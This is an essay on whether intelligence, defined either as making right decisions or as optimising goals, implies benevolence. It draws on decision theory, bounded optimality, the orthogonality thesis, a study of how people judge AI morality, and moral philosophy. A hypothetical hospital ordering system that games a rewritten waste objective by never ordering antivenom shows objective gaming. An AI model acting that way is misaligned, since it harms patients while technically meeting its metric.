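# Two definitions of intelligence, and whether either implies benevolence: making right decisions and optimising designed goals

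## The two definitions and the question they raise

Intelligence has no agreed definition, in animals or in machines. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an e-book on artificial intelligence (AI), recounts that the AI researcher Shane Legg once collected seventy-one definitions. Two kinds of definition bear on the old question of whether a more intelligent machine would also be kinder.

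Under the right-decision definition, intelligence is the ability to make good decisions with the available information. An agent is more intelligent if it does this more reliably, whether it is choosing a chess move or deciding how to care for a sick child.

Under the goal-optimising definition, intelligence is how well a system achieves its goals, whether somebody gave it those goals or it acquired them along the way. The definition puts no condition on what the goals are. Engineers build such a system from a goal, sensors (any channels that bring in information about the world) and heuristics (rules or learned shortcuts that pick an action without working out every consequence).

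The two definitions have different authors and separate histories. Bryson (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "the capacity to do the right thing at the right time" and traces the idea to an 1882 book on animal behaviour. In *What is Intelligence?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, instead uses "optimization power", an agent's power to shape the world according to its preferences. Many people draw on both definitions. Poole and Mackworth (2026), in *The Essence of Intelligence*, describe AI as the making and study of agents that "act appropriately", which sounds like deciding rightly, but they also list goals and preferences among an agent's inputs, alongside its observations and prior knowledge. *ACI 9 What is Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts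 the two ideas more bluntly. It starts from the formula that an intelligent system does the right thing, but rejects the pursuit of a final goal as an account of how. It proposes that the system should follow examples of right action, much as a court follows precedent.

Philosophers call a definition teleological when it defines a thing by its purpose. *Tracing Back the Roots of the Concept of Teleology* (Cardoso, 2022) explains that the Greek *telos* means end, purpose or goal. Aristotle counted purpose among his four kinds of cause. A statue's material cause is its marble, its formal cause is the sculptor's plan, and its final cause is what the statue is for. A knife is easiest to define by its purpose. Flint, steel and ceramic knives share little except that they are for cutting, and anyone who knows this also knows what makes a knife good. The right-decision definition likewise defines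 intelligence by its purpose, which is to decide well, whether it runs on neurons or silicon.

The label could mislead, because the goal-optimising definition also involves goals. Those goals belong to the particular system, however, and an engineer can describe a machine that achieves its goals very well without any view on what intelligence is for. The knife example suggests a problem for anyone who hopes to derive benevolence from a definition by purpose, since a sharp knife cuts well whoever holds it.

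### The terms

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. A fuller version of Bryson's wording, in BBVA OpenMind's *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society*, requires the capacity to perceive contexts for action, to act, and to connect the two. By that standard, plants and thermostats are intelligent. Nobody thinks a thermostat is kind, so "the right thing" in this wording cannot have much moral meaning.

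An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues to help it reach a final goal. Saving money is an instrumental goal for most people, who have no interest in the balance itself. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by a stated standard, so the same outcome can have high utility by a shareholder's standard and very low utility by a patient's. An artificial system's objective is the quantity its makers designed or trained it to increase or reduce.

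Capability is how well a system can bring about outcomes, whatever its aims, and is a broader notion than intelligence. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* gives the example of a man who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. He can now achieve far more of his goals, but he is no more intelligent. The paper therefore proposes measuring intelligence by dividing an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses, an approach MIRI also adopts.

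Benevolence is caring about the welfare of others for its own sake. In the terms just given, a benevolent agent has other people's welfare among its final goals. An agent that treats people well only because doing so serves its other goals is not benevolent, even if it behaves identically. Suppose two couriers drive medicine to a remote clinic, one for a bonus and the other because a stranger may die. Both make the same trip, but without the bonus only the second would go. Good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of benevolence when an agent has other reasons to behave well.

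An AI that isn't benevolent may be uncaring rather than malicious, and an uncaring system can still do a great deal of damage. The AI theorist Yudkowsky includes both possibilities in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, where he writes that an artificial mind's actions might be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring".

### A hospital and its antivenom

A hypothetical rural hospital in snake country lets a software system decide each day whether to order more antivenom. Antivenom is expensive and expires, and weeks can go by without a bite.

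The system's stock objective is to keep enough vials in the fridge for the patients who turn up while throwing away as few as possible. Its ordering rules include reordering when the count falls below a set level, or earlier if a public holiday is about to stop deliveries. It works out a demand forecast from past admissions, the season and the weather.

An engineer who holds the goal-optimising definition can describe all of this in its terms. The stock objective is the goal, and the ordering rules are the heuristics. The fridge count, admissions records and weather reports come in through the sensors, and the forecast turns them into an expectation about the coming days. To find out how intelligent the system is, the engineer would count a year's shortages and expired vials and compare them with a rival system's results for the same fridge.

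Someone who holds the right-decision definition would more naturally pick a single day and ask whether the system was right to order, given the information it had that morning. Perhaps stock was low, the weather had turned hot and the supplier had warned of delays. If the system ordered and no patient came, the decision may still have been a good one.

The two ways of marking the system will agree on most days, but they give different results when the objective is a bad one. Suppose an administrator, under pressure about waste, rewrites the objective so that only expired vials count. A capable system will soon find the perfect policy for this objective, which is never to order anything, since an empty fridge contains nothing that can expire. The system has then performed brilliantly by the goal-optimising definition, but by the right-decision definition it seems to have made a string of terrible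 decisions despite having good information, since the forecast still shows patients on the way. That second verdict holds unless "right" means only right by the system's own objective.

The original system was not benevolent either. Patients did well under it because a sensible person had chosen an objective that tracked their needs, but that objective measured their welfare only indirectly, by counting vials.

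### Why the choice of definition seems to matter

If intelligence means making right decisions, then a vastly intelligent machine decides rightly nearly all the time, including when its decisions affect other people. Such a machine sounds good by definition, and it would be odd to fear it. If intelligence means reaching goals, a vastly intelligent machine sounds only as good as its goals, and more intelligence in pursuit of a bad goal makes matters worse. This second definition fits naturally with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

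People talk past each other in public about what "intelligent" means. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell took part in a Munk Debate on the risks of AI. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on the event, argues that they hardly disagreed about powerful autonomous systems. On this reading, Russell used "intelligent" to mean something close to powerful, while Mitchell used it to mean something close to friendly, benevolent or helpful. The commentator would have liked to hear them debate whether systems that are powerful but not friendly threaten humanity's survival.

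*Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* proposes resolving disputes of this kind by banning the disputed word. For example, two people argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, because one uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air and the other uses it to mean an experience in somebody's head. Once each says what they mean, they have nothing left to argue about.

Defining intelligence to include good will doesn't settle whether a system also comes to care about anyone as it gets better at bringing about outcomes. Suppose a speaker insists that no machine is truly intelligent unless it has good will. This doesn't show that the next powerful machine will have any. If it has none, the speaker will call it something other than intelligent, but the people in its way will be no safer.

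The right-decision definition contains an idea that deserves consideration whatever words we use. Finding out what one ought to do may be part of finding things out generally, so a mind that is very good at discovering truths might also discover moral ones and act on them. Stuart Armstrong wrote *General purpose intelligence* to argue against what he treats as an instinct, that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality" and all would be well. He wanted people who hold this view to argue for it rather than just assume it, as they usually do.

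### What people expect of an intelligent machine

People do have this instinct, at least in Britain. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. In the five main studies, people read a short description of an imaginary AI called OmegaAI, or of a man called Tom, and gave their impressions, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

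In one of these studies, 695 participants read what experts had found about the agent. Some read that its intelligence was extremely high and others that it was very low, while the rest read the same about its morality. In the supplement by Myers and Everett, the average morality rating was 2.55 for the unintelligent OmegaAI and 3.49 for the intelligent one, compared with 4.25 and 4.85 for Tom. So people expected a more intelligent machine to be more moral, though they still rated the highly intelligent OmegaAI below the average person in morality. They also rated more moral agents as more intelligent.

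That study defined intelligence loosely, as reasoning, understanding and solving problems, so a participant could easily have counted some moral insight as part of it. Myers and Everett addressed this in two further studies, of 353 and 362 people, by telling participants to think only of the agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it was working towards. This is almost exactly the goal-optimising definition. They also distinguished moral competence (knowing moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong) from moral motivation (concern to avoid harm, the wish to help others, and fairness).

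The distinction matters because almost anyone would grant that competence rises with intelligence, but benevolence requires moral motivation, and skill at reaching "whatever goal" gives no grounds to expect more of that. Participants expected it to rise with intelligence anyway. In the study of 353, the description of the agent's intelligence accounted for half of the otherwise unexplained variation in the competence ratings and 16% of it in the motivation ratings. In the study of 362, a scientific breakthrough turned a very unintelligent agent into a superhuman one, and the expected rise in moral motivation was about twice as large for the machine, OmegaAI, as for the man, Tom, with standardised effects of 1.07 and 0.56. Myers and Everett reasonably find this remarkable. Humans live by cooperation, which gives a clever human some reason to behave decently, but there is less reason to suppose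 that this is true of a machine. When a last group of 365 estimated the change directly on a slider, the difference between machine and man disappeared, but people still expected the motives of both to improve.

The same 365 participants expected the breakthrough to make the agent both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Myers and Everett write that greater intelligence raised trust in every study, but their supplement includes an exception. In a pilot study, participants read that an OmegaAI comparable to ChatGPT had suddenly become superintelligent. Trust fell slightly, from 3.82 to 3.64, and perceived danger rose from 4.06 to 4.89. The morality rating rose from 3.22 to 3.46, the smallest change Myers and Everett report for a machine's overall morality. That pilot started from the kind of AI people actually use, so the large effects elsewhere may come partly from the contrast with a machine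 that is incompetent at everything.

There are other reasons for caution. The participants were judging short fictions. The fairness question asked partly about being unbiased and impartial, and an incompetent machine can fail at that without any ill will. Participants might also have assumed that OmegaAI had decent developers. Myers and Everett doubt this, because people drew the same inference about Tom and because the story mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence. Their argument is convincing for Tom but less so for OmegaAI, since participants could easily imagine that a company with a reputation to protect was behind a breakthrough in machine learning.

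People's expectations of machines cannot establish what machines will be like, and those expectations could be roughly correct today for the wrong reason. Myers and Everett cite work finding that more capable AI systems tend to match human moral judgments better. They attribute this mostly to deliberate and costly safety training, and expect the pattern to fail in a capable system that never had that training. Even where the training works, they add, it produces a system that "behaves as if it cares", and people who believe such a system is concerned for human welfare may be attributing more to it than its makers put in.

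## Intelligence as making the right decision with the information available

### The definition in its authors' words

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published *Do the Right Thing*, which treats artificial intelligence as the design of agents that do the right thing. Furcy (1999), summarising the opening chapter, describes two rival accounts of what that is. Researchers who worked with formal logic took it to be a series of actions that the agent can prove, from its beliefs, will achieve its goals. Decision theorists, who study choice under uncertainty, took it to be the series with the highest expected payoff. In real life, an agent can rarely prove that a plan will work, and a plan that is sure to achieve its goal may have drawbacks that outweigh the goal. Russell (2017) points out in *Defining Intelligence* that a traveller who wants to reach a place does not want to die on the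 way.

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) later dropped the word "right". It called machines intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives", and defined human intelligence the same way. This also fits the goal-optimising definition, but it belongs here because "can be expected to" means that Russell judges an action by its prospects, given what the agent has perceived, rather than by its outcome. His simplest example is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight while it senses rising glucose and tumbles when it senses less. Its behaviour depends on what it perceives and tends to get it fed, so it has a little intelligence.

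Bryson defines intelligence as doing the right thing at the right time, so timing is part of the definition. She describes it as a process that happens at a particular place and time and uses time, space and energy. Adding a second computer has limited benefit, because two machines take slightly more than half the time of one and use slightly more energy in total. She writes that "no one is really ever that smart" because nobody can think of everything.

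Rosenbloom (2023) gives the most systematic version in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* ("explorting" blends exploring and exploiting). He describes a rational agent as one that chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals, and defines immediate intelligence as what the mind of such an agent provides. Cumulative intelligence adds to this learning over a lifetime, and full-spectrum intelligence further adds much else that people have, including language, feelings and collaboration.

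All these authors judge an agent's decisions by what was right given the information it had, but they differ over what sets the standard for a right decision. Russell uses the agent's objectives, and Rosenbloom uses its goals, which he understands broadly enough to include following a norm. Bryson does not specify the standard.

### The expected-utility rule

Decision theory turns "right" into a calculation:

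EU(a | e) = Σₛ P(s | e) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is an action open to the agent, *e* is all the evidence the agent has when it decides, and *s* is a possible state of the world, such as one where a snakebite patient arrives today. P(s | e) is the probability of that state given the evidence, and U(a, s) is the utility of taking action *a* in that state. Multiplying these two numbers for each possible state and adding up the results (Σₛ) gives the action's expected utility, EU(a | e). The right decision is the action with the highest expected utility, and if two actions tie for the highest, both are right.

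In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian credit the formal statement of this rule to Ramsey in 1931 and to von Neumann and Morgenstern in the 1940s. They add that perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because the expectation uses the agent's own beliefs.

"The agent's own beliefs" is too generous a standard for defining intelligence. A hospital clerk might be convinced, against every admissions record he has seen, that snakes never bite in hot weather. By his own beliefs, he would be right to order no antivenom in a heatwave. But drawing sensible beliefs from evidence is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, so P(s | e) should be the probability supported by the evidence. The formal part of Russell and Subramanian's paper avoids the problem by using a designer's probabilities instead. The designer has a range of environments in mind and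 scores the agent on its average result across them.

### Whether to order antivenom

The hospital in snake country shows how the rule works. An order costs 200. If a patient needs antivenom and there is none, the loss is 5,000, which has to cover both the harm to the patient and the helicopter to the city. To keep the sums short, we treat each morning as a separate decision that starts with an empty fridge, and we assume that an order always arrives in time. The chance of a patient needing antivenom that day is 0.1.

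Ordering costs 200 whether or not the need arises. Not ordering has a one in ten chance of costing 5,000 and otherwise costs nothing, so its expected cost is 500. With costs in place of utilities, the right decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, so the hospital should order. It should do so whenever the chance of need is above 0.04, because at 0.04 the expected cost of not ordering is also 200.

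The hospital now gets a forecast. It is "low" on 80% of days, when the chance of need is 0.02, and "high" on the other 20%, when the chance is 0.42. The average chance over all days is still 0.1.

| What the hospital knows | Share of days | Chance of need | Cost of ordering | Average cost of not ordering | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 100% | 0.10 | 200 | 500 | Order |
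| Forecast reads "low" | 80% | 0.02 | 200 | 100 | Do not order |
| Forecast reads "high" | 20% | 0.42 | 200 | 2,100 | Order |

With the forecast, the hospital's average daily cost is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. Without it, the cost was 200. The forecast is therefore worth 80 a day, and the hospital should pay up to that much for it. Decision theorists call this the value of information. It is the expected cost of deciding as well as possible without the information, minus the expected cost of doing so with it.

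The gain comes entirely from the low days, when the forecast changes the decision and saves 100 on average. On high days the hospital would have ordered anyway. If the chance of need were 0.05 on low days and 0.30 on high days, the forecast would be worth nothing, because both chances are above 0.04 and the hospital would order every day. A perfect forecast would let it order only on the one day in ten when a patient was coming. The average cost would fall to 20, so a perfect forecast is worth 180.

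An agent judged only on what it knows can still be wrong to remain ignorant, because whether to gather information is itself a decision, which the value of information helps us assess. A clerk who never opens the weather report is right, on what he knows, to order every morning. But if reading the report takes effort worth 5 and saves 80 on average, he was wrong to leave it unopened, provided he had some idea of how good the forecasts are.

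### Right decisions that turn out badly

A hospital that follows the forecast will have no antivenom for an arriving patient on 2% of low days, or about six days a year. The decision not to order was still right each time, however terrible the result. On 58% of high days, the hospital orders antivenom and no patient comes, which is harmless.

Hindsight is an even worse guide when there is no forecast. The right policy is then to order every morning, even though the hospital will waste its 200 nine times out of ten. A rival manager who never orders anything can claim to have been right on 90% of days. He may even save money for a while. In a month of thirty days the cautious hospital spends 6,000, and he comes out ahead if no more than one patient turns up, which has a probability of about 18%. Over a full year he has almost no chance of coming out ahead. Results do show who decides well,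 but it can take many of them to see the difference.

The rival manager is a kind of gambler, and roulette gives a clearer example. A woman bets 100 on a single number. The wheel has 37 pockets, and a win pays 3,500. On average she loses about 2.70, so if money is all she cares about, the bet is a mistake even if her number comes up. It might not be a mistake if she needed 3,500 by midnight and had no better way to get it, because the last few hundred would then be worth far more to her than the first. If her number came up five times in a row, an observer could sensibly suspect that she knew something about the wheel.

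The bacterium raises a harder question about what "available" means. Russell imagines surroundings in which every trail of rising glucose leads to a spot of phenol, which is poisonous to *E. coli*. The bacterium keeps following the trails because it cannot learn. It responds as well as it can to what it perceives, and each time the result is a disaster that any observer could have predicted. A rat that had survived one such trail would have evidence against taking the next, so the same choice would be wrong for the rat. This is presumably why Rosenbloom includes memories as well as sensations in his definition. It is also a good reason to treat the ability to learn as a further kind of intelligence, as he does, since an agent can make the best use of its information and still have very little of it.

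### When there is no time to work it out

If the hospital buys the forecast from a weather service, the 80 is the value of new information. But if the hospital could work out the forecast from admissions records and weather readings already on its computer, the 80 is the value of a calculation. An agent with unlimited time would already have done that calculation, along with every other one that might affect the decision.

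No real agent is like that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that anything with a body has limited senses, limited processing speed and an imperfect memory. It suggests such agents may pose the most serious challenge to theories of how one ought to think or act. It is hard to blame people for failing to do what a theory requires if they have no means of working out what that is.

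According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon set out in 1955 to replace the perfect rationality of his discipline's "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. He later called this bounded rationality. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a level set in advance and then stopping. A hospital manager satisfices if she rings suppliers only until she finds one that can deliver by evening for under 250. Russell and Subramanian grant that this describes many real agents, but object that Simon never developed it into a general account of how a limited agent should be designed.

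An obvious repair is to maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort spent on deliberation, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 under the name type II rationality. But working out the ideal amount of thinking also takes thinking, and Russell and Subramanian observe that this problem is often harder than the original one. In his 2017 piece, Russell argues that it makes no sense to ask which action is rational for a system that cannot calculate which action is rational, and that we should instead ask how to set the system up so that it does best on average in the decisions it will face.

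Making the right decision with the information available is the idea behind bounded optimality. Let M be a machine, *l* a program that it can run, and **E** a set of environments, each with its own probability. V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility of the outcomes when M runs *l* in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest V of all the programs M can run. Perfect rationality requires the best possible pattern of responses, even if no machine could produce it in time. A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs and at least one of them must have the highest V.

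In chess, for example, a program that searches every line of play to the end will eventually find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian reckon that it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it will have lost on time long before then. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, gives the more urgent case of a pedestrian in the path of a car, where deciding to pull them away is little use if the decision takes you more than a few seconds.

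Russell and Subramanian also give a numerical example. An agent has three rules for choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for an answer worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for an answer worth 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the agent runs the rules in that order, it has the 0.2 answer after 2 seconds and the 0.5 answer after 7, and it never finishes the third rule. It acts on the best answer it has when the deadline comes, which is worth 0.25 on average. If it ran only the most accurate rule, it would finish in time 30% of the time and average 0.21, so that rule is the wrong one to rely on. If the agent knew that it had exactly 6 seconds, it should run only the 5-second rule.

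"Right" must therefore mean something like the best decision the agent could have worked out, given its evidence, time and machinery. This is a standard for programs, and a good program can still make mistakes. A quick rule that serves the hospital well all year may give the wrong decision one day when an hour's analysis would have given the right one. If nobody could have known beforehand that this decision warranted an hour's analysis, the decision-maker was not at fault.

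Bounded optimality may be too lenient a test of intelligence. A thermostat does the best that a thermostat can, and the best possible chess program for an old computer with eight megabytes of memory is bounded-optimal even if it loses to every modern rival. A machine can be bounded-optimal without being intelligent, because it only has to use its resources well, however limited they are. To compare the intelligence of two agents, one should compare V itself, the quality of the decisions they actually achieve across the same environments, perhaps adjusted for what each had to work with.

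Human errors can be excused in the same way. Russell reports that many researchers now reinterpret the evidence of human irrationality as evidence of bounded optimality, treating our characteristic errors as side effects of a program well suited to human hardware. *Resource-rational analysis* presents this as a promising way to reconcile the mind's most impressive abilities with its apparent failures of reason, and it may well be. But Russell says that the result follows "if you make enough assumptions", and a theorist with enough freedom to choose the limits could make almost any blunder look optimal. The approach is persuasive only when there is independent evidence for the limits.

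### Knowing the odds and choosing badly

Ignorance and lack of time do not explain every bad decision. A pharmacist with a "high" forecast in front of him may know that the chance of need is 0.42, know both costs, and be able to do the sum in his head. He may still not order, because ringing the supplier means twenty minutes on hold.

By the right-decision definition he has chosen unintelligently, although his knowledge and reasoning are sound. That seems slightly off, as most people would call him lazy rather than stupid. His dislike of spending twenty minutes listening to hold music is unlikely to make the decision right by his own standards, because it would have to be strong enough to outweigh an expected saving of 1,900. And if we could justify any choice by assuming a strong enough dislike of the alternative, no choice would ever count as bad.

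A better reply is that the definition concerns an ability, and one lapse does not remove an ability. But if the pharmacist lapses every time, his knowledge does not help his patients, and an agent that never acts on its good judgment does not reliably decide well. Here the definition departs from ordinary usage, which allows for brilliant people who consistently make bad decisions. An advocate of the definition could accept this, since Bryson and Russell both define intelligence by what an agent does, and something can contain knowledge without making decisions, as an encyclopedia does.

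### A table of stored answers

The opposite case is an agent that always chooses well but seems to have no thoughts. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write out every sensible conversation of a certain length, such as an hour. At each turn, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and replies with the next line. It could talk as well as a person for the full hour. Block concluded that the machine would have no intelligence of its own, and that any intelligence it displayed would be the programmers'.

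A small version of the machine could be a list on the hospital's wall. If the fridge can contain 0 to 20 vials, the forecast can be low or high, and a public holiday may or may not be coming, there are 84 possible situations. Somebody could work out the right decision for each and write it on the list. A porter who followed the list would order correctly every day without knowing what antivenom is, but the list surely isn't intelligent.

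Anyone who judges agents only by their decisions will have difficulty denying that the lookup table is intelligent. Russell and Subramanian write that what matters about an agent at first is "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks". They describe an agent in the abstract as a mapping from each possible history of what it has perceived to an action, and a complete table is such a mapping.

One objection is that the table would be too large. A conversation of only 1,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 30, could go in about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ ways, whereas the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. No real machine could hold the table, so it could never be the bounded-optimal program for one. But this doesn't answer Block, whose argument requires only that such a table be possible. If a machine did have enough storage, the table might well be the best program for it.

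Another objection is that the table only repeats someone else's work. Bryson's account supports this only in part. She holds that much of intelligence consists in reusing computation that has already been done, because there is never time to start from scratch when one has to act. People inherit the results through their culture and their genes. If reusing earlier work didn't count as intelligence, hardly anyone would be intelligent. Russell makes a similar point about *E. coli*. Evolution built the basic design of the human brain, just as it built the bacterium's behaviour into its genes, so that origin is not enough reason to deny that the bacterium is intelligent.

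Russell's next remark suggests a better distinction. Organisms could not inherit knowledge of where the glucose would be, or where you would leave your keys, so they evolved a way of finding things. Block's programmers had to foresee every case, because their table only has answers for the cases it lists. If the hospital's supplier begins to offer delivery within the hour, every line on the porter's sheet may be wrong, and the porter cannot discover this from the sheet, whereas a program that works from costs and probabilities needs only one new number.

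So the definition works best as a measure of something between a single decision and the thinking behind it. A single decision is too small a sample and too exposed to luck, and the thinking matters mainly because it lets an agent act well in situations nobody prepared it for. Russell and Wefald took much the same position in 1991, arguing that rationality belongs to programs and their behaviour over time. Russell and Subramanian compare this with a move in moral philosophy from judging individual acts to judging general policies for acting. Block would probably still object, since he could always enlarge the table to include the new delivery times. I think a defender of the definition would then have to accept that an impossible object would count as intelligent.

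### The costs in the calculation

The hospital's decisions all rested on two numbers, a loss of 200 for an order and 5,000 for a patient without antivenom, and the expected-utility rule takes such numbers as given. If the loss from a shortage were 1,000 instead, with the same evidence and reasoning, the expected loss from not ordering without a forecast would be 100. That is less than the 200 for an order, so the right decision would be to leave the fridge empty. If the loss from a shortage were 400, even a "high" forecast would not justify an order, because the expected loss from not ordering would be 0.42 × 400 = 168.

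The patients' welfare enters the calculation only through the number 400, and the evidence would not show that this number was too low. With a better forecast, the hospital would know more exactly how many patients to expect, and a faster computer would apply the same number to them sooner. Russell and Subramanian treat utility as external to the agent, part of the problem its designer sets. Someone has to choose it, whether by consulting the agent's aims or some standard that holds for everyone.

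## What makes a decision right: the agent's own aims or reasons that hold for everyone

Suppose the hospital's manager sets the loss from a shortage at 400 and so orders nothing, even when the forecast is "high". Two people could agree on every fact about snakes, suppliers and prices and still disagree about whether he made the right decision, because they mean different things by "right".

In the thin sense, a decision is right if it serves the agent's own aims as well as the available information allows. If the figure of 400 really reflects how much the manager cares, he decided rightly. In the thick sense, a decision must also fit the reasons for having some aims rather than others, which may include moral reasons. The manager can then calculate correctly and still decide wrongly, because he gives his patients too little weight.

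The thin sense does allow some criticism of aims. The manager may have typed 400 when he meant 4,000, or he may never have thought about what venom does to a leg. In either case he is wrong by standards he already holds. But if he learns what venom does, checks the figure and still wants 400, the thin sense provides no further grounds for criticising his aim.

Under the right-decision definition, a decision can be right because it serves the agent's own aims (the thin sense) or because it is supported by reasons that hold for everyone. Supporters of the two senses disagree about whether information can ever show that something is worth caring about. Russell uses the thin sense, judging decisions by the agent's objectives, while Bryson's wording fits either.

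### What a utility number leaves out

The expected-utility rule doesn't decide between the two senses, although the word "utility" can make it seem to. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) points out that the "utility" in a utility function is different from the "utility" in utilitarianism, the moral theory that tells people to bring about the most welfare. A utility function can score outcomes by any standard. A machine that maximises utility sounds beneficial only if "utility" is taken to mean welfare, and the paper criticises discussions of "beneficial AI" for shifting from one meaning to the other.

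"Should" is ambiguous in a similar way. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that rational choice theory, the economist's account of good decisions, presumes a correct answer to what people should do. But the theory's answer is correct only relative to the preferences it attributes to them. It can imply that the manager should leave the fridge empty, given his 400, without implying that 400 is a decent number.

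*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that a utility also leaves out the reasons behind it. Two managers might both set the loss from a shortage at 5,000, one because she cares about her patients and the other because he fears being sued, and nobody could tell from the numbers which of them was benevolent.

According to the same paper, people probably cannot always put their values on a single scale. A manager might be unable to say how much money a patient's leg is worth, even after long reflection. If so, the thin sense sometimes doesn't determine which decision is right, because the agent's own aims don't settle the question. The reasons that hold for everyone might not settle it either, so the thick sense doesn't guarantee an answer.

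### Hume, Aristotle and Kant

David Hume gave the classic defence of the thin sense in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he called reason "the slave of the passions". He thought reason could find the means to what people want but could not tell them what to want. It was not contrary to reason, he wrote, to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) explains how Hume reached this view. Hume thought that reasoning deals only with beliefs, which can be true or false. Desires cannot be true or false, so reason can fault a desire only when it rests on a false belief. For example, a nurse's desire to inject a patient from a certain vial is unreasonable in this indirect way if the nurse thinks the vial contains antivenom but it contains salt water.

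Parfit replies that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. A woman who stops to help an injured stranger would normally give the injury as her reason, and would find it odd to cite her own desire to help. If reasons usually come from what makes an aim worth having, there may be no reason to pursue some aims. This describes ordinary thinking well, but a follower of Hume can answer that the injury gives her a reason only because she cares about strangers. Parfit accepts that some reasons do depend on what a person wants. For example, the fact that a book explains the causes of the First World War gives someone a reason to read it only if they want to know those causes.

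In a short essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, Yudkowsky adapts Hume's argument to artificial minds. He argues that an agent's preferences contain information that its beliefs do not. For any mind that prefers a galaxy of happy creatures to a galaxy of paperclips, one can imagine a slightly different mind with the same beliefs and the opposite preference. This is persuasive as a claim about which minds are possible, but it leaves open whether the second mind is making a mistake. Someone who uses the thick sense would say that it is.

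Aristotle had a separate word for each of the two senses of intelligence. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes cleverness as the ability to hit whatever target one sets, and says that it is admirable if the target is noble and mere villainy if it is not. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the ability to deliberate well about how to live, and he held that nobody could have it without being good. He also held that people get the right targets from good character, which comes from upbringing and habit, so on his account becoming cleverer does not make a badly brought-up person wise.

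Immanuel Kant gave reason a larger role. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished commands that apply only to people with a certain aim, such as "leave now if you want to catch the train", from commands that apply whatever one's aims. His test for the second kind was whether one could will everybody to follow the principle one acts on. A man who borrows money on a promise he knows he can't keep fails the test, because if everybody did so, nobody would believe such promises. Kant thought such commands bound every rational being, human or not, so in principle they would bind a sufficiently rational machine.

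Neither Aristotle nor Kant thought that great intelligence makes a person good, so even if one of them was right, it wouldn't follow that a highly intelligent machine would be good. The *Groundwork* opens by listing intelligence, wit and judgment among the gifts that can become extremely harmful in someone with a bad will, and it adds that a scoundrel's coolness makes him more dangerous. Reason in Kant's full sense involved much more than cleverness.

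### The man who does not care about future Tuesdays

Parfit invented a case that separates the thin and thick senses without involving morality. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he doesn't care about any that will happen on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he cares about what he is feeling as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs. He knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much, that he will be the one to feel it, and that the days of the week are a convention.

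Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Suppose that on Saturday he must choose between an agonising operation on Tuesday and a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He gives Tuesday's pain no weight, so choosing the agony is right in the thin sense that it serves his aims on Saturday. Parfit calls the preference irrational, because the fact that a pain will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

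Agreeing with Parfit requires accepting the thick sense, even if the man is criticised for incoherence, which a defender of the thin sense can also object to. *examples of irrational desires* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, faults him for failing to treat like cases alike, and would call a more even set of desires more coherent. But his preferences are consistent in the sense decision theory requires, since he never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. His Tuesdays and Wednesdays are "like cases" only if the day of the week doesn't matter, and he thinks it does. To say that he is wrong about this is to criticise his aims.

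A second way to keep the thin sense is to count his aims over the whole week. On Tuesday he will regret the choice he made on Saturday, so in making it he works against himself. This is a fair complaint about Parfit's original man, but it doesn't apply to a man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it.

The philosopher Sharon Street has defended this second man. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to her, Street argues that he looks less irrational once we imagine him in detail. During his Tuesday operation he may be as calm as a monk walking on hot coals, and may hardly suffer. The paper responds by offering him a choice meant to remove this calm. A machine will give him either the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, after he has been brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on the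 real Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about pain on Tuesdays after all, while if he chooses the intense suffering, he can no longer claim that he wouldn't really suffer.

This repairs the example well, but the final judgment still rests on intuition, as the post says. A follower of Hume can still call the man extremely strange without calling him irrational. Parfit thought the case mattered because most people have a milder version of the same attitude. They put off an ordeal just to have it further away, even when they know the delay will make it worse. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he says Tuesday indifference resembles this bias and is just "more obviously arbitrary".

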